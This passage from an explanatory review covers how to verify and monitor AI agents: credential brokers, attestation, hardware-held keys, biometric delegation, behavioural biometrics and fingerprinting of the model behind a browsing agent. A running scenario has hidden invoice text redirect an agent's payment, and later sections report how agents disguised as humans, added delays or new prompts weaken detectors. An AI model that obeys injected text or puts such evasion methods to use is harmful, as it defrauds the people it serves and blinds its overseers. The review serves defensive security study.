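The next test measured how much a compromised sub-agent could reach. In 2,000 random scenarios in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, a sub-agent with a broad bearer token could reach all of them. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5, which was the average size of a subtask, because the broker allowed exactly the actions each subtask included. A sub-agent that needs 300 actions for its work could still misuse all 300. The useful result, as Dantuluri and Sundi also argue, is that the number of reachable actions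 doesn't grow when the company adds more tools.

Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a narrower token took about 5.4. These times are too short to include a network trip, which a broker on another machine would add.

The attack succeeded in one further test, where the attacker could present the victim's workload identity along with the stolen token. The authors expected this and report it as an assumption of the design. The broker is therefore only as secure as the system that issues identities, and an intruder who controls the harness's machine may inherit everything the harness is permitted to do.

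The experiment didn't use a live model, and the authors haven't connected the broker to any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. Their claim to have blocked the confused deputy also depends on how narrow the token's permissions are. If the accounts agent's token permits payments of up to $5,000 to any account, the broker will approve the payment that the 11:30 invoice redirects, but it will refuse if the token limits payments to the suppliers' approved accounts.

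Most agents are far from this standard. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each.

### Remote attestation

SPIRE relies on the machine's operating system to describe the harness honestly. Attestation is signed evidence of what software is running and on what hardware, and in its stronger forms it doesn't depend on the operating system's honesty. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the machine's owner. The usual exchange has five steps:

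1. A verifier, which might be the company's identity service, sends a nonce.
2. The hardware reports a measurement, which is a hash of the software loaded into the protected area.
3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the values it expects for approved software.
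5. If everything matches, the verifier can release a key or a token to the protected program.

The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report. A verifier can repeat the exchange at any time, for example before every large payment, but repetition helps only if the measurement covers what might change. If the hardware measures the software only at launch, the 13:00 report will match the 09:00 report even if the harness has loaded a new prompt from a database in between. To detect the 10:50 edit, the company would have to include the prompt in the measurement and make the protected software record every later change. One recently proposed draft protocol ties an agent's identity to an attestation of its model and policy.

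The accounts agent needs two attestations, because its harness runs on the company's server and its model on the provider's. If the provider's report includes a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the model that appears at 10:15 will have a different hash. The harness's encrypted connection must also end inside the measured environment, because otherwise the provider could attest one machine and answer from another. If the provider offers no attestation, the customer can judge the model only by its answers.

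Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran language models on Nvidia's H100 chips in protected mode and lost 4–8% of throughput, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 when they configured the software well, but 30–40% with standard settings. They compared runs on the same physical machine, so the comparison is fairly clean, though they work for a company called Confidential.ai. They attribute the slowdown to a fixed delay for each operation that the main processor starts, which larger batches spread out, and to encrypting traffic between chips.

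These figures are for running the model in protected mode. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that adding its attestation layer caused no further slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work in which swapping one model for another took longer in protected mode. This delay matters to a provider that serves many models from the same chips.

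A provider without protected graphics chips can instead run attested code on the main processor. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a system that does this and treats the graphics chip as untrusted. The graphics chip does the heavy calculations for attention, the step in which a model relates the words of its input to one another. The attested code then uses secret random values to check each result before accepting it.

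Attestation still depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of protected hardware by observing side effects such as timing or by tampering with the machine's memory. An attacker who extracts the signing key can produce convincing reports for software that isn't running. A verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, because every report relies on its certificates. Designers commonly leave physical attacks out of their threat models. This is reasonable when the attacker is remote, but less so for model substitution, where the suspect is the provider, who may have physical access to the machine.

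### Keys that the agent never holds

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, applies these ideas to the problem Drift exposed, that of agent credentials stored where an intruder can copy them. The November design borrows from passkeys, which let people log in with a key kept in secure hardware on their phone or laptop. Passkeys need a person to confirm each use, so an unattended agent can't use them directly.

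In the design, a separate program called the authenticator creates a different key for each service and keeps the keys hidden from the model. To pay a supplier, the accounts agent requests a signature from the authenticator. The harness supplies the bank's address from the live connection, so a model that has followed a malicious link can't obtain a signature for the bank and use it somewhere else. The authenticator also checks a mandate, which the finance manager has signed with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and the expiry time. For a $7,000 invoice, the manager would receive a summary on their phone and approve that one payment.

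A service may not want to study every manufacturer's attestation format, so Ganesan reduces them to four levels:

| Level | Protection for the key |
|---|---|
| 3 | A trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code and measures the harness |
| 2 | Dedicated security hardware, with the rest of the machine's software unprotected |
| 1 | The platform's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud identity alone |
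| 0 | Ordinary software |

A bank could then require level 2 for payments. Several events can revoke a credential during a task, such as a failed repeat attestation or a revocation message sent through the Shared Signals standard. Each signature also carries a counter that must rise every time, and if it doesn't, the service assumes somebody has cloned the key. The design is one of the few in which a change to the running software could automatically end an agent's access.

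Ganesan hasn't built a full version of the design and reports no measurements. The paper applies it to five real incidents and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained the other two, but this is the author's judgment. At level 2, the usual level for a laptop, the hardware prevents anyone from copying the key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator tries to serve only processes that it launched itself, but an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check.

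### Tying a grant to a human face

The finance manager's passkey shows that someone used the manager's device. BIND, the system in *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026), instead ties the grant to the manager's face. It mixes a new photograph of the user with the agent's identifier and permissions, so that a service can recover those details only with a similar enough face.

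The difficulty is that two photographs of one person never produce identical data, while cryptography normally needs an exact match. BIND converts the photograph into a string of bits, *b*. It also encodes the encrypted agent details as a longer string, *A*, with enough redundancy to correct errors, as a scratched CD still plays. It then combines the two bit by bit with exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree:

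*S* = *b* ⊕ *A*

The agent carries *S* as part of its delegation token. When the agent presents it, an identity provider takes the bits *b′* from the user's stored photograph and calculates

*b′* ⊕ *S* = *A* ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *b′*)

The result is *A* with an error wherever the two photographs differ. In the best setting, the code expands 1,024 bits of agent details to 3,072 bits and can correct errors in about 14% of them, or 430. Photographs of the same person usually differ by less than that, but photographs of different people usually differ by more, and then the calculation returns nothing useful.

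On CFP-FF, a set of frontal photographs, this setting recovered the details for 96% of genuine pairs and no impostor pairs. Every rate reported for this dataset is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, which suggests about 500 comparisons of each kind. With no errors in 500 trials, the actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. The same set-up recovered 84.8% of genuine pairs when the agent details grew to 4,096 bits, and 89.2% on Multi-PIE, a dataset with more varied poses and lighting. On a third dataset it accepted 0.12% of impostors. Benjamin and colleagues leave a fuller security analysis for later.

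The user supplies a new photograph only when authorizing the agent. Later checks compare the token with the stored photograph, so they give strong evidence of who authorized the agent but none of whether that person still agrees. The finance manager could leave the company at noon and BIND would return the same answer at 12:30. New sub-agents would also need another photograph from the user. The paper suggests limiting this to critical tasks.

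### The same software on new input

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) separates evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a particular request satisfies a policy, and evidence of what the agent did. None of these can replace the others. The paper's prototype proves that a request satisfies a policy without revealing private details, but it doesn't yet include the circumstances of the request, such as the state of the resource. The paper also leaves open how to prove that the agent took the action that the system approved.

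A perfect link between approval and action wouldn't show why the agent requested the action. Even if the company had adopted everything above by 11:30, the hidden text in the invoice could still lead the agent to request the attacker's payment, and every signature and measurement would match. A language model is supposed to respond differently to different inputs, so a hash of its weights can't show what it will do with an invoice it has never seen.

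Attestation does make such an incident easier to investigate. If the reports from before and after the payment match, the company can largely rule out a changed model or an edited prompt and start with what the agent read that morning.

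## Continuous behavioural biometrics in people, and what carries over to agents

If a finance manager leaves an unlocked laptop unattended, a colleague can sign with the manager's key and every signature will be valid. But the colleague will probably type and move the mouse differently, which behavioural biometrics can detect. The idea goes back at least to a 1980 RAND Corporation report on keystroke timing, and some security researchers now want to extend it to AI agents.

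### From keystrokes to a trust level

On the finance manager's laptop, a typing check would work like this:

1. During enrolment, the manager types as usual while software records when each key goes down and comes up.
2. The software turns these times into features. If the manager presses T at 0 milliseconds, releases it at 95 and presses H at 140, the hold time for T is 95 milliseconds and the flight time between the two keys is 45.
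3. Later in the session, the software collects a window of new behaviour, perhaps one word. A trained model scores how closely it resembles the enrolment samples.
4. The software compares the score with a threshold.
5. One odd window proves little, so a system may also keep a running trust level that rises with good scores and falls with poor ones. If trust falls too far, the system locks the session or asks for a new login.

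A simple rule for the last step might set the new trust level at 80% of the old level plus 20% of the latest score. Suppose trust stands at 0.9 and the system locks below 0.5. If the manager types clumsily for one window and scores 0.3, trust falls to 0.78 and the manager keeps working. An intruder who scores 0.1 in every window lowers trust to 0.74, 0.61, 0.51 and then 0.43, so the system locks after four windows. A lock level of 0.4 would interrupt the manager less often but give the intruder a fifth window.

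*Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level system that first checks the rhythm in which the user types a password at login. The second level monitors the user's ordinary typing afterwards and returns the user to the password check if the typing looks wrong. Ordinary typing is harder to check because the words keep changing, so the second level calculates 85 timing features for each word and combines the scores of four neural networks.

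People's typing also changes with practice, tiredness and injury. Dibya and colleagues found a statistically significant change in the typing of 66.7% of users over 110 days. Their password model keeps most of its parameters fixed and adjusts a small part to follow the user. An intruder could exploit this by shifting the profile a little at a time, so the training penalizes adjustments that move too far from the original.

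Mouse checks use movement instead of key times. Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, take 125 consecutive cursor positions and calculate the distance between every pair:

*D*<sub>ij</sub> = √((*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>)² + (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>j</sub>)²)

The result is a grid of 125 by 125 numbers. The method turns this grid into a picture, using the colour channels to add the cursor's speed and position on the screen. An image-recognition network already trained on photographs then learns to recognise each user's pictures.

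A trust score can also feed into a zero-trust system. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (Lantzos, Syrigos and colleagues, 2026) describes a score designed for a policy decision point to use alongside its other information. The score is calculated from an Android phone's logs of network connections, battery use and nearby Wi-Fi. Fewer than 1% of normal records caused a false alarm, but all the normal data came from one phone in one week, so the test can't show whether the system would tell two owners apart.

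### Error rates on recorded data

For the password level, Dibya and colleagues used recordings of 133 people typing "greyc laboratory". They enrolled each person on the first 25% of their sessions and tested on the last 60%, often weeks or months later. The equal error rate was 3.77%.

The free-text test used 75 people, and the equal error rate rose to 10.05%. At a threshold that accepted 5% of impostor samples, the system wrongly rejected 16.47% of genuine ones. This still improves on simpler methods. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) tried a basic statistical comparison on free text from the same collection, and its plot gives an equal error rate of 21.4%, although its text puts the rate nearer 35%.

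The password result is uncertain because the paper reports it inconsistently. At a false acceptance rate of about 5%, the paper gives the share of genuine attempts accepted as 96.87% in one place and 88.26% in another. If the lower figure is right, the equal error rate must be between 5% and 12%.

Li and colleagues tested their mouse method on four public datasets. The table uses the version that records horizontal and vertical speed separately:

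| Behaviour | People | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typing a fixed password (Dibya and colleagues) | 133 | 3.77% |
| Typing free text (Dibya and colleagues) | 75 | 10.05% |
| Mouse, remote office work, impostors seen in training (Li and colleagues) | 10 | 5.21% |
| Mouse, remote office work, unseen impostors (Li and colleagues) | 10 | 12.70% |
| Mouse, stock-trading game (Li and colleagues) | 24 | 4.94% |
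| Mouse, everyday use, same mouse and monitor for all (Li and colleagues) | 28 | 6.16% |
| Mouse, everyday use, each person's own computer (Li and colleagues) | 21 | 0.84% |

The two office-work figures matter most for security. In the easier test, the impostors were other users whose movements were in the network's training data. When the impostors were not in that data, the error rate more than doubled. An older method did worse, with its error rate rising from 7.17% to 23.55%. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks partly learned where on the screen each person tends to work, which may not help against a stranger.

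A biometric model can easily learn a person's circumstances instead of their habits. The excellent result on people's own computers may come partly from the model recognizing the computers. In the password study, the most informative of the 231 features was the day of the week. Dibya and colleagues think people type differently on Mondays and Fridays. Participants may also have tended to take part on the same days each week, in which case the model partly learned their timetables.

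### How far the results hold outside the laboratory

*FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the design of a test can make a system look better than it is. It reviewed 30 studies of touchscreen behaviour and found that every one made at least one design choice that distorted its results. The median study had about 40 users and two sessions. In 80% of the studies, the people who played impostors had also supplied training data, but a real system would rarely have training data from its impostors.

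They then collected 1.2 million touch strokes from 515 people to measure the effects. Training on the impostors' data changed the equal error rate by 2.55 percentage points. Training on samples from the whole period, including days after the test samples, changed it by 3.8 points. In a common setting, the choices together changed it by 8.9 points. A touch system with a published rate of 5% might therefore be nearer 14% under a realistic test. This makes very low figures hard to interpret, such as the 0.27% that *BioMoTouch* (2026) reports for a combination of touch and motion sensors.

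The keystroke and mouse results above all come from recordings that researchers analysed afterwards. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) concerns faces, but it includes a useful comparison between controlled and everyday phone use. It uses a running trust score with a lock threshold:

| Conditions | Lock threshold | Genuine recordings locked | Average time to lock out an intruder |
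|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 0.5 | 0% | 14 seconds |
| Everyday use | 0.5 | 22.3% (27 of 121) | 9 seconds |
| Everyday use | 0.4 | 8.3% (10 of 121) | 20 seconds |

The system locked out the intruder in every recording. But its false rejection rate rose from zero in controlled conditions to more than one in five in ordinary life. A more lenient threshold only partly fixed this, and it doubled the time the intruder had before being locked out.

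Banks have an obvious use for these methods, but comparable field results from banks are hard to find. Biometric Update's *Agentic AI pushes financial sector toward continuous identity* quotes several identity companies in favour of continuous checks but gives no bank's error rates. A bank probably wouldn't operate at the equal error rate. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) treats a false acceptance rate of 0.1% as the target for a deployed system. The free-text system rejects 16.47% of genuine samples at a 5% false acceptance rate, and it would reject more at 0.1%.

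### Twenty windows in a row

If a check wrongly rejects a genuine window with probability *p*, and the windows are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* windows is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At the free-text system's false rejection rate of 10.05%, about 88% of genuine 20-window sessions (1 − 0.8995²⁰) would have at least one false rejection. At the stricter setting's 16.47%, about 97% would. If every word led to a decision, someone typing 40 words a minute would complete 20 windows in half a minute. To interrupt only 5% of such sessions, the check would need a false rejection rate of about 0.26% per window.

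Real windows aren't independent, because whatever makes one window look wrong often affects the next. For example, a manager with a bandaged finger types oddly all afternoon. In the face study, 21 of the 27 wrongly locked recordings had reduced facial visibility, which can easily last for many frames. In the extreme case, where a session's windows all pass or fail together, only 10.05% of genuine sessions would have a false alarm, but each of those would have 20. The true share of genuine sessions with a false alarm lies between 10% and 88% for a given system, and its designers can find it only by testing whole sessions.

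The same dependence can help an intruder who happens to type like the manager. They will probably pass the tenth window as easily as the first, so checking more often doesn't catch them.

Designers deal with both problems by pooling evidence before they act. Li and colleagues found single windows of mouse movement impractical for authentication and averaged the scores of several. Suppose the free-text system made one decision for every five windows and raised an alarm only if at least three failed. If the windows were independent, the false rejection and false acceptance rates per decision would both fall from 10.05% to 0.87%. Over 20 windows, or four decisions, the share of genuine sessions with a false alarm would fall from 88% to 3.4%.

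The more the windows depend on one another, the less pooling helps. If all five always pass or fail together, it doesn't improve accuracy. Pooling also gives the intruder more time, as Georgiev and colleagues point out.

Dibya and colleagues also assume independence when they multiply the error rates of their two levels, 3.77% and 10.05%, to estimate that an impostor has a 0.38% chance of getting past both. This estimate is probably too low, because an impostor whose rhythm resembles the user's on the password may also resemble it in ordinary typing. And someone who sits down at an unlocked laptop after the login faces the password level only if the monitoring rejects them.

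### Software that imitates people

Most of these error rates are for impostors who don't try to imitate the user. Dibya and colleagues didn't test an attacker who uses generative AI to copy a particular person's rhythm. Such an attacker would need samples, which malware can collect. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) concludes that someone who has recorded a user's keystrokes can easily copy the rhythm, and that typing alone isn't secure enough against strong attackers. Richer signals may be harder to copy. *BioMoTouch* reports false acceptance rates below 0.90% against three kinds of attack, including mimicry and artificial replicas.

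*QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (Lotto, Marchiori and Conti, 2026) tests whether a detector can recognize software-generated typing without knowing who the real user is. Its targets are malicious USB devices that pose as keyboards. It starts from 18,816 sessions of human typing, creates artificial versions with the same text but different timing, and trains detectors on hold and flight times alone.

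The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a detector scores a random artificial session as more machine-like than a random human one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Given 70 keystrokes, a detector trained on a mixture of imitations had an AUC above 0.9 against most of them, but only about 0.71 against two. Those two were among the simpler imitations, so more sophisticated imitations weren't always harder to detect.

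Detectors trained on one kind of imitation were often nearly perfect against that kind but poor against others, so an attacker can choose a kind that the defender didn't train on. The tests also used generated timing data without passing it through a real USB device, and they didn't measure how often the detector would interrupt people in ordinary use.

*Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the touch behaviour of people with that of AI agents that operate phone apps. Two trained classifiers distinguished unmodified agents from people with near-perfect accuracy. After the researchers modified the agents to look more human, rules that examined only one feature became much less accurate. One based on pauses fell to about 53% accuracy in an offline test, little better than guessing.

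The trained classifiers, which combined 24 features, were harder to evade. In live social media tasks, the modifications lowered one classifier's accuracy to no less than 87.5%, while the other's stayed at about 98% or higher. Some combinations of changes made the agents easier to detect. For now, a defender who combines many features seems to have the advantage in this setting, although the researchers didn't test the detectors that platforms use.

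These detectors all rest on the assumption that software shouldn't be typing or tapping, but the accounts agent is software that has permission. Two technology specialists at the International Monetary Fund, quoted by Biometric Update, warn that fraud models based on human behaviour "become ineffective" when agents start payments. A bank that accepts agents can't treat machine-like behaviour as a sign of fraud and has to identify which machine it is dealing with.

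### Copies, servers and hijacked agents

Biometrics work on people partly because each person has one body. Otsuka and colleagues observe that human authentication relies on a single embodied identity, which persists between sessions and is hard to clone, and that agents have nothing equivalent. Anyone can rent the same commercial model that a company's agent runs on.

Suppose the intruder who copied the token at 09:40 runs the same model in the same harness, with a similar prompt. His agent's behaviour scores will then follow much the same distribution as those of the company's agent. If the threshold accepts 90% of the company's windows, it will also accept about 90% of his. In the ideal case of an exact copy,

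false acceptance rate = 1 − false rejection rate

at every threshold, which is no better than guessing. Pooling more windows doesn't help, because there is no difference between the two agents to accumulate. Imitation is also much cheaper than with people. To copy the manager's typing, an intruder has to record it and reproduce it, but to copy the agent's habits he only has to pay for the model.

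Behavioural biometrics also depend on stable habits. Fatigue and injury don't affect a model with fixed weights, but an agent's behaviour can change completely between two requests if the provider replaces the model, whereas the manager's typing changes over months. A sudden change should be easier to detect than a gradual one, although a legitimate upgrade would also produce one.

An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on what it is doing. Even in people, habits carry over poorly between tasks. When Dibya and colleagues applied their password model to free text, its accuracy fell from at least 96% to 32.75%. An agent that switches from matching invoices to answering suppliers' emails uses different tools in a different order, so a profile from the first task may not fit the second.

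Timing is particularly unreliable. In the phone study by Zhu and colleagues, one agent usually paused for 5 to 10 seconds between actions, while another took 50 to 80. The researchers attribute these pauses to the time the models take to produce output. For a model that runs on a provider's servers, this time depends on the chips, the network and the number of other customers. If the provider adds faster chips at 10:15, the accounts agent may speed up with no change to its model, prompt or purpose. A timing check could then raise an alarm, possibly for every copy of the agent at once, whereas people have bad typing days at different times. Timing is also easy to fake, because the harness can add delays on purpose.

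Prompt injection defeats behavioural biometrics in a different way. A change in the manager's typing suggests that someone else has sat down, but a manager fooled by a fraudster's fake invoice still types the payment in the usual rhythm. Similarly, when the accounts agent reads the hidden text at 11:30, the same model calls the payment tool in its normal style, so a check that recognizes the model should pass it. Tying the grant to the manager's face, as Benjamin and colleagues do, doesn't help either, because the manager did authorize this agent.

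### The case for biometrics of agents

In *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) think behavioural biometrics could work better on agents than on people, because agents follow programmed objectives and constraints, which makes their patterns easier to define and monitor precisely. They propose monitoring how an agent interacts with other systems, makes decisions, uses computing resources and communicates.

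Their argument has some force, because a harness can log every tool call exactly, without the noise of a keyboard or touchscreen. Enrolment is also easier for an agent. Dibya and colleagues recommend ten sessions of password typing, about five minutes in all, because longer enrolment brings diminishing returns and tries people's patience. A company could run the accounts agent a thousand times on old invoices before giving it a live one.

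Otsuka and colleagues conclude instead that an agent's behaviour can't serve as an identity signal, because the same prompt can lead to materially different actions. This seems too strong. Nobody types a word with exactly the same timing twice, but behavioural biometrics still work to a degree because they compare statistical patterns. Researchers have also recognized language models from patterns in their ordinary actions.

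Copies of a model share a fingerprint, which is a drawback only when the company wants to know who holds the credential. If it wants to know which model is running, the check should accept every genuine copy and reject a different model. Behavioural checks are therefore much better suited to catching the substitution at 10:15 than the token theft at 09:40 or the hidden text at 11:30.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's legitimate adaptation is difficult to distinguish from malicious compromise. False alarms make this harder. An agent that acts every two seconds from 09:00 to 13:00 takes 7,200 actions, or 360 windows of 20. If the windows were independent, even a false rejection rate of 0.1% per window would produce at least one false alarm in about 30% of genuine sessions.

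A system can easily settle a doubtful case with a person by asking them to log in again. This doesn't work for the accounts agent, because its harness still holds the right key after a model substitution. The company would need another follow-up, such as a signed report from the provider on which model is running, or a pause until the finance manager has looked at the pending payments.

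## Recognizing the model from an agent's ordinary actions

Two models can do the same job equally well and still pause, scroll and click differently. In passive fingerprinting, a checker looks for these differences in an agent's normal work, without asking the agent anything. This is the closest counterpart to checking a finance manager's typing, and it is meant to detect the model substitution at 10:15.

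### Fourteen models and one page script

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website could recognize the model behind a visiting agent. They connected 14 models to the same harness, Midscene.js, which gives a model screenshots of a web page and turns its output into clicks, typing and scrolling. Five were commercial services, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and nine were open-weight models that the researchers ran themselves. All are older than today's leading models. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks once. The tasks came from two sets of questions to answer from Wikipedia and two sets of products to find on Amazon.

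If the accounts agent paid suppliers through the bank's website, the bank could use the same method:

1. A script in the web page records every click, keypress, scroll and page change, with its time in milliseconds.
2. Software reduces the session to 41 numbers. Some describe timing, such as the average pause between clicks or whether the agent slows down in the second half. Others describe where on the screen it clicks, how far it scrolls, how often it goes back a page, and what share of its keypresses are keys like Enter and Backspace.
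3. A classifier compares these numbers with labelled sessions from each candidate model and names the likeliest one.

The researchers tried five classifiers. The best overall was XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. They gave it no network addresses or browser details, since an agent can fake those.

They report most results as macro-F1, which averages a score computed for each model. A model's score is high only if the classifier recognizes most of that model's sessions and rarely attributes other models' sessions to it. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing among 14 models scores about 0.07. XGBoost scored 0.79 and 0.75 on the Wikipedia tasks and 0.74 and 0.73 on the Amazon tasks.

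The paper's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for a single model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. Other models were harder to recognize. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66% and 75%, depending on the task, and the lowest score was 45%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on one of the shopping tasks. So how well the check works depends a lot on which model the company uses.

Identifying the model is easier when there are fewer candidates. With two models to choose between, macro-F1 was about 0.97. A company that suspects its provider of switching to one particular cheaper model is therefore better able to identify the model than a website that any agent could visit.

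Lugoloobi and colleagues found no significant correlation between a model's accuracy on one of the Wikipedia tasks and how recognizable it was (*r* = 0.14), so the classifier wasn't simply sorting good agents from bad ones. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) also reports that coding agents with the same success rate can take different paths to a solution. This matters for detecting substitution, because a provider would presumably choose a replacement that still gets the work done.

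### How many actions it takes

A check during a task has to work before the task is over. Lugoloobi and colleagues gave their classifier only the first part of each test session:

| Events observed | Average macro-F1 | Models with F1 of at least 0.5 (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 8.5 |
| 75 | 0.68 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 13.0 |
| Complete session | 0.75 | 13.8 |

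(The counts of models are averages over the four tasks.)

An event is smaller than a tool call. If an agent types a supplier's name into a search box, each letter can be an event, so ten events may amount to one word. At one event every two seconds, 100 events would take a little over three minutes. By then the classifier is close to its best performance, which is well short of perfect, and waiting for more events improves it very little.

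The early figures are probably too low. The researchers trained this classifier on complete sessions, which have higher counts of clicks and pages than the first ten events do. A classifier trained on short stretches might do better on them.

The later figures may be too high for the 10:15 problem, though, because Lugoloobi and colleagues tested only sessions that a single model produced from start to finish. Suppose the accounts agent has already produced 300 events when the provider switches models. After another 100, three quarters of the record still comes from the old model, so a score for the whole session would change slowly. The bank could look only at the latest 100 events, but it would then need enrolment samples from the middle of tasks and would lose one of the most useful features, the time before an agent's first action.

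### Other changes that look like a new model

In further experiments, they kept the set of models the same and changed something else between training and testing:

| What changed | Candidate models | Score from guessing | Macro-F1 without the change | Macro-F1 after the change | Macro-F1 after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 6 | 0.17 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
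| Task prompt | 4 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Task, on the same website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.41–0.56 | 0.71–0.81 |
| Website | 14 | 0.07 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | Not tested |
| Software serving the model | 3 | 0.33 | Not reported | 0.83–0.84 | 0.94–0.97 |

The second harness, Browser Use, gives the model the page's underlying text as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on one harness did about as well as guessing on the other. The fingerprint depends on both the model and the harness, because the model decides how to use the actions that the harness makes available. A website has to collect samples from each of the many harnesses its visitors use. A company running its own agent has an easier job because it knows which harness it uses, but it may have to enrol the agent again whenever it updates that harness.

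The researchers tested whether changing the prompt could hide an agent's model. They replaced a general shopping instruction with a fixed procedure: make one concise search, inspect the results in order, avoid going back to pages, take one action at a time and stop after choosing the best product. Macro-F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443. Retraining on sessions with the new prompt raised it to 0.955, so the models still behaved differently from one another under the procedure, but in different ways than before.

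The new prompt therefore failed as a disguise. For a company that wants to verify its own agent, the first drop is more worrying, because the classifier often mistook the same model for a different one after a legitimate new instruction. If the accounts agent's developer prescribed a new order for checking invoices, the bank might suspend a genuine agent. The tested prompt was a much bigger change than the 10:50 edit to the price tolerance, and a small edit might well have no visible effect. The experiment also covered only four open-weight models on one shopping task.

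Unlike an outsider, the company knows about a planned prompt before the agent uses it. It could run the agent with the new prompt on old invoices and retrain the classifier before releasing the change. A classifier trained on both prompts scored 0.889 on the old one and 0.910 on the new one, so adding a second prompt to the training data needn't spoil the check for the first.

The classifier could fail when only the questions changed, even on the same website. On one set of Wikipedia questions, its F1 for recognizing Qwen3.5-27B was 97% after training on that set, but less than 2% after training on a different set. Training on both sets mostly fixed this. An enrolment for the accounts agent should therefore include every kind of work it does, not just a large number of invoices.

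Without added delays, the most informative features were about timing: how much the pauses varied, how long the agent waited between clicks and how soon it first acted. When the researchers inserted random delays between actions, the classifier's performance dropped sharply as the delays grew. Retraining on delayed sessions largely restored it, and the retrained classifier relied more on which keys the agent pressed and where it clicked.

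Retraining helps a verifier with delays it has seen before, but probably not much with an unexpected slowdown at the provider. The results were more encouraging when the researchers ran three models on different serving software, where the classifier still scored 0.83 to 0.84. It scored 0.70 to 0.73 without any timing information, so the choice of actions alone provides a good deal of evidence. The researchers didn't vary the chip type or server location, which a commercial provider may change without telling anyone.

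### Models that nobody has enrolled

All of these scores come from closed-set tests, in which the correct model is always among the candidates. But a provider could substitute a model the company has never sampled. To test this open-set case, Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time, trained the classifier on the other 13 and measured how well it flagged the omitted model as unknown.

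The measure was AUROC (another name for AUC), here the chance that the classifier rates a random session from the unknown model as less familiar than a random session from a known one. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one Wikipedia task. Seed-2.0-Lite was very easy to recognize when the classifier had been trained on it, but as an unknown model it scored only 0.38 to 0.47 on three of the four tasks. That is worse than guessing, because the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more familiar than sessions from models in the training data.

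An AUROC of 0.60 is very weak for access control. If the scores of known and unknown models followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.60 would mean an equal error rate of about 43%. Even an AUROC of 0.84 would mean about 24%, much worse than the 10% for people typing free text.

The company's problem is a little easier than this test suggests, because it only needs to establish that the new model isn't GPT-5.4, not that the model is unknown. If the classifier mistakes an unfamiliar model for Gemini, the company still gets its alarm. The dangerous mistake is identifying an unfamiliar model as GPT-5.4, and the paper doesn't report how often that happens.

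### Agent products and their programmed habits

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) reports much better results on a different question, whether browsing agents can be told apart. The researchers recorded seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Each completed about 1,000 runs on a website they had built, with tasks in flight booking, shopping and a discussion forum. A classifier using 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse use separated the agents with an F1 of 0.999. Its performance levelled off after about three minutes of a session.

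However, these are products, each with its own harness, and many of the behaviours that identify them come from the harness. According to Skyvern's published code, it enters all but the last 20 characters of a long text at once, then types those 20 characters 10 milliseconds apart. Browser Use clears each text field before filling it, which roughly doubles one type of event on a form. If either vendor replaced the model, these behaviours would probably remain, and a check based on them would miss the change.

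Such habits also depend on the task. When Wang and colleagues tested the classifier on a task it hadn't trained on, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to at least 0.93, but those details describe the machine and its settings more than the agent's behaviour. The classifier could identify only the seven agents it had trained on.

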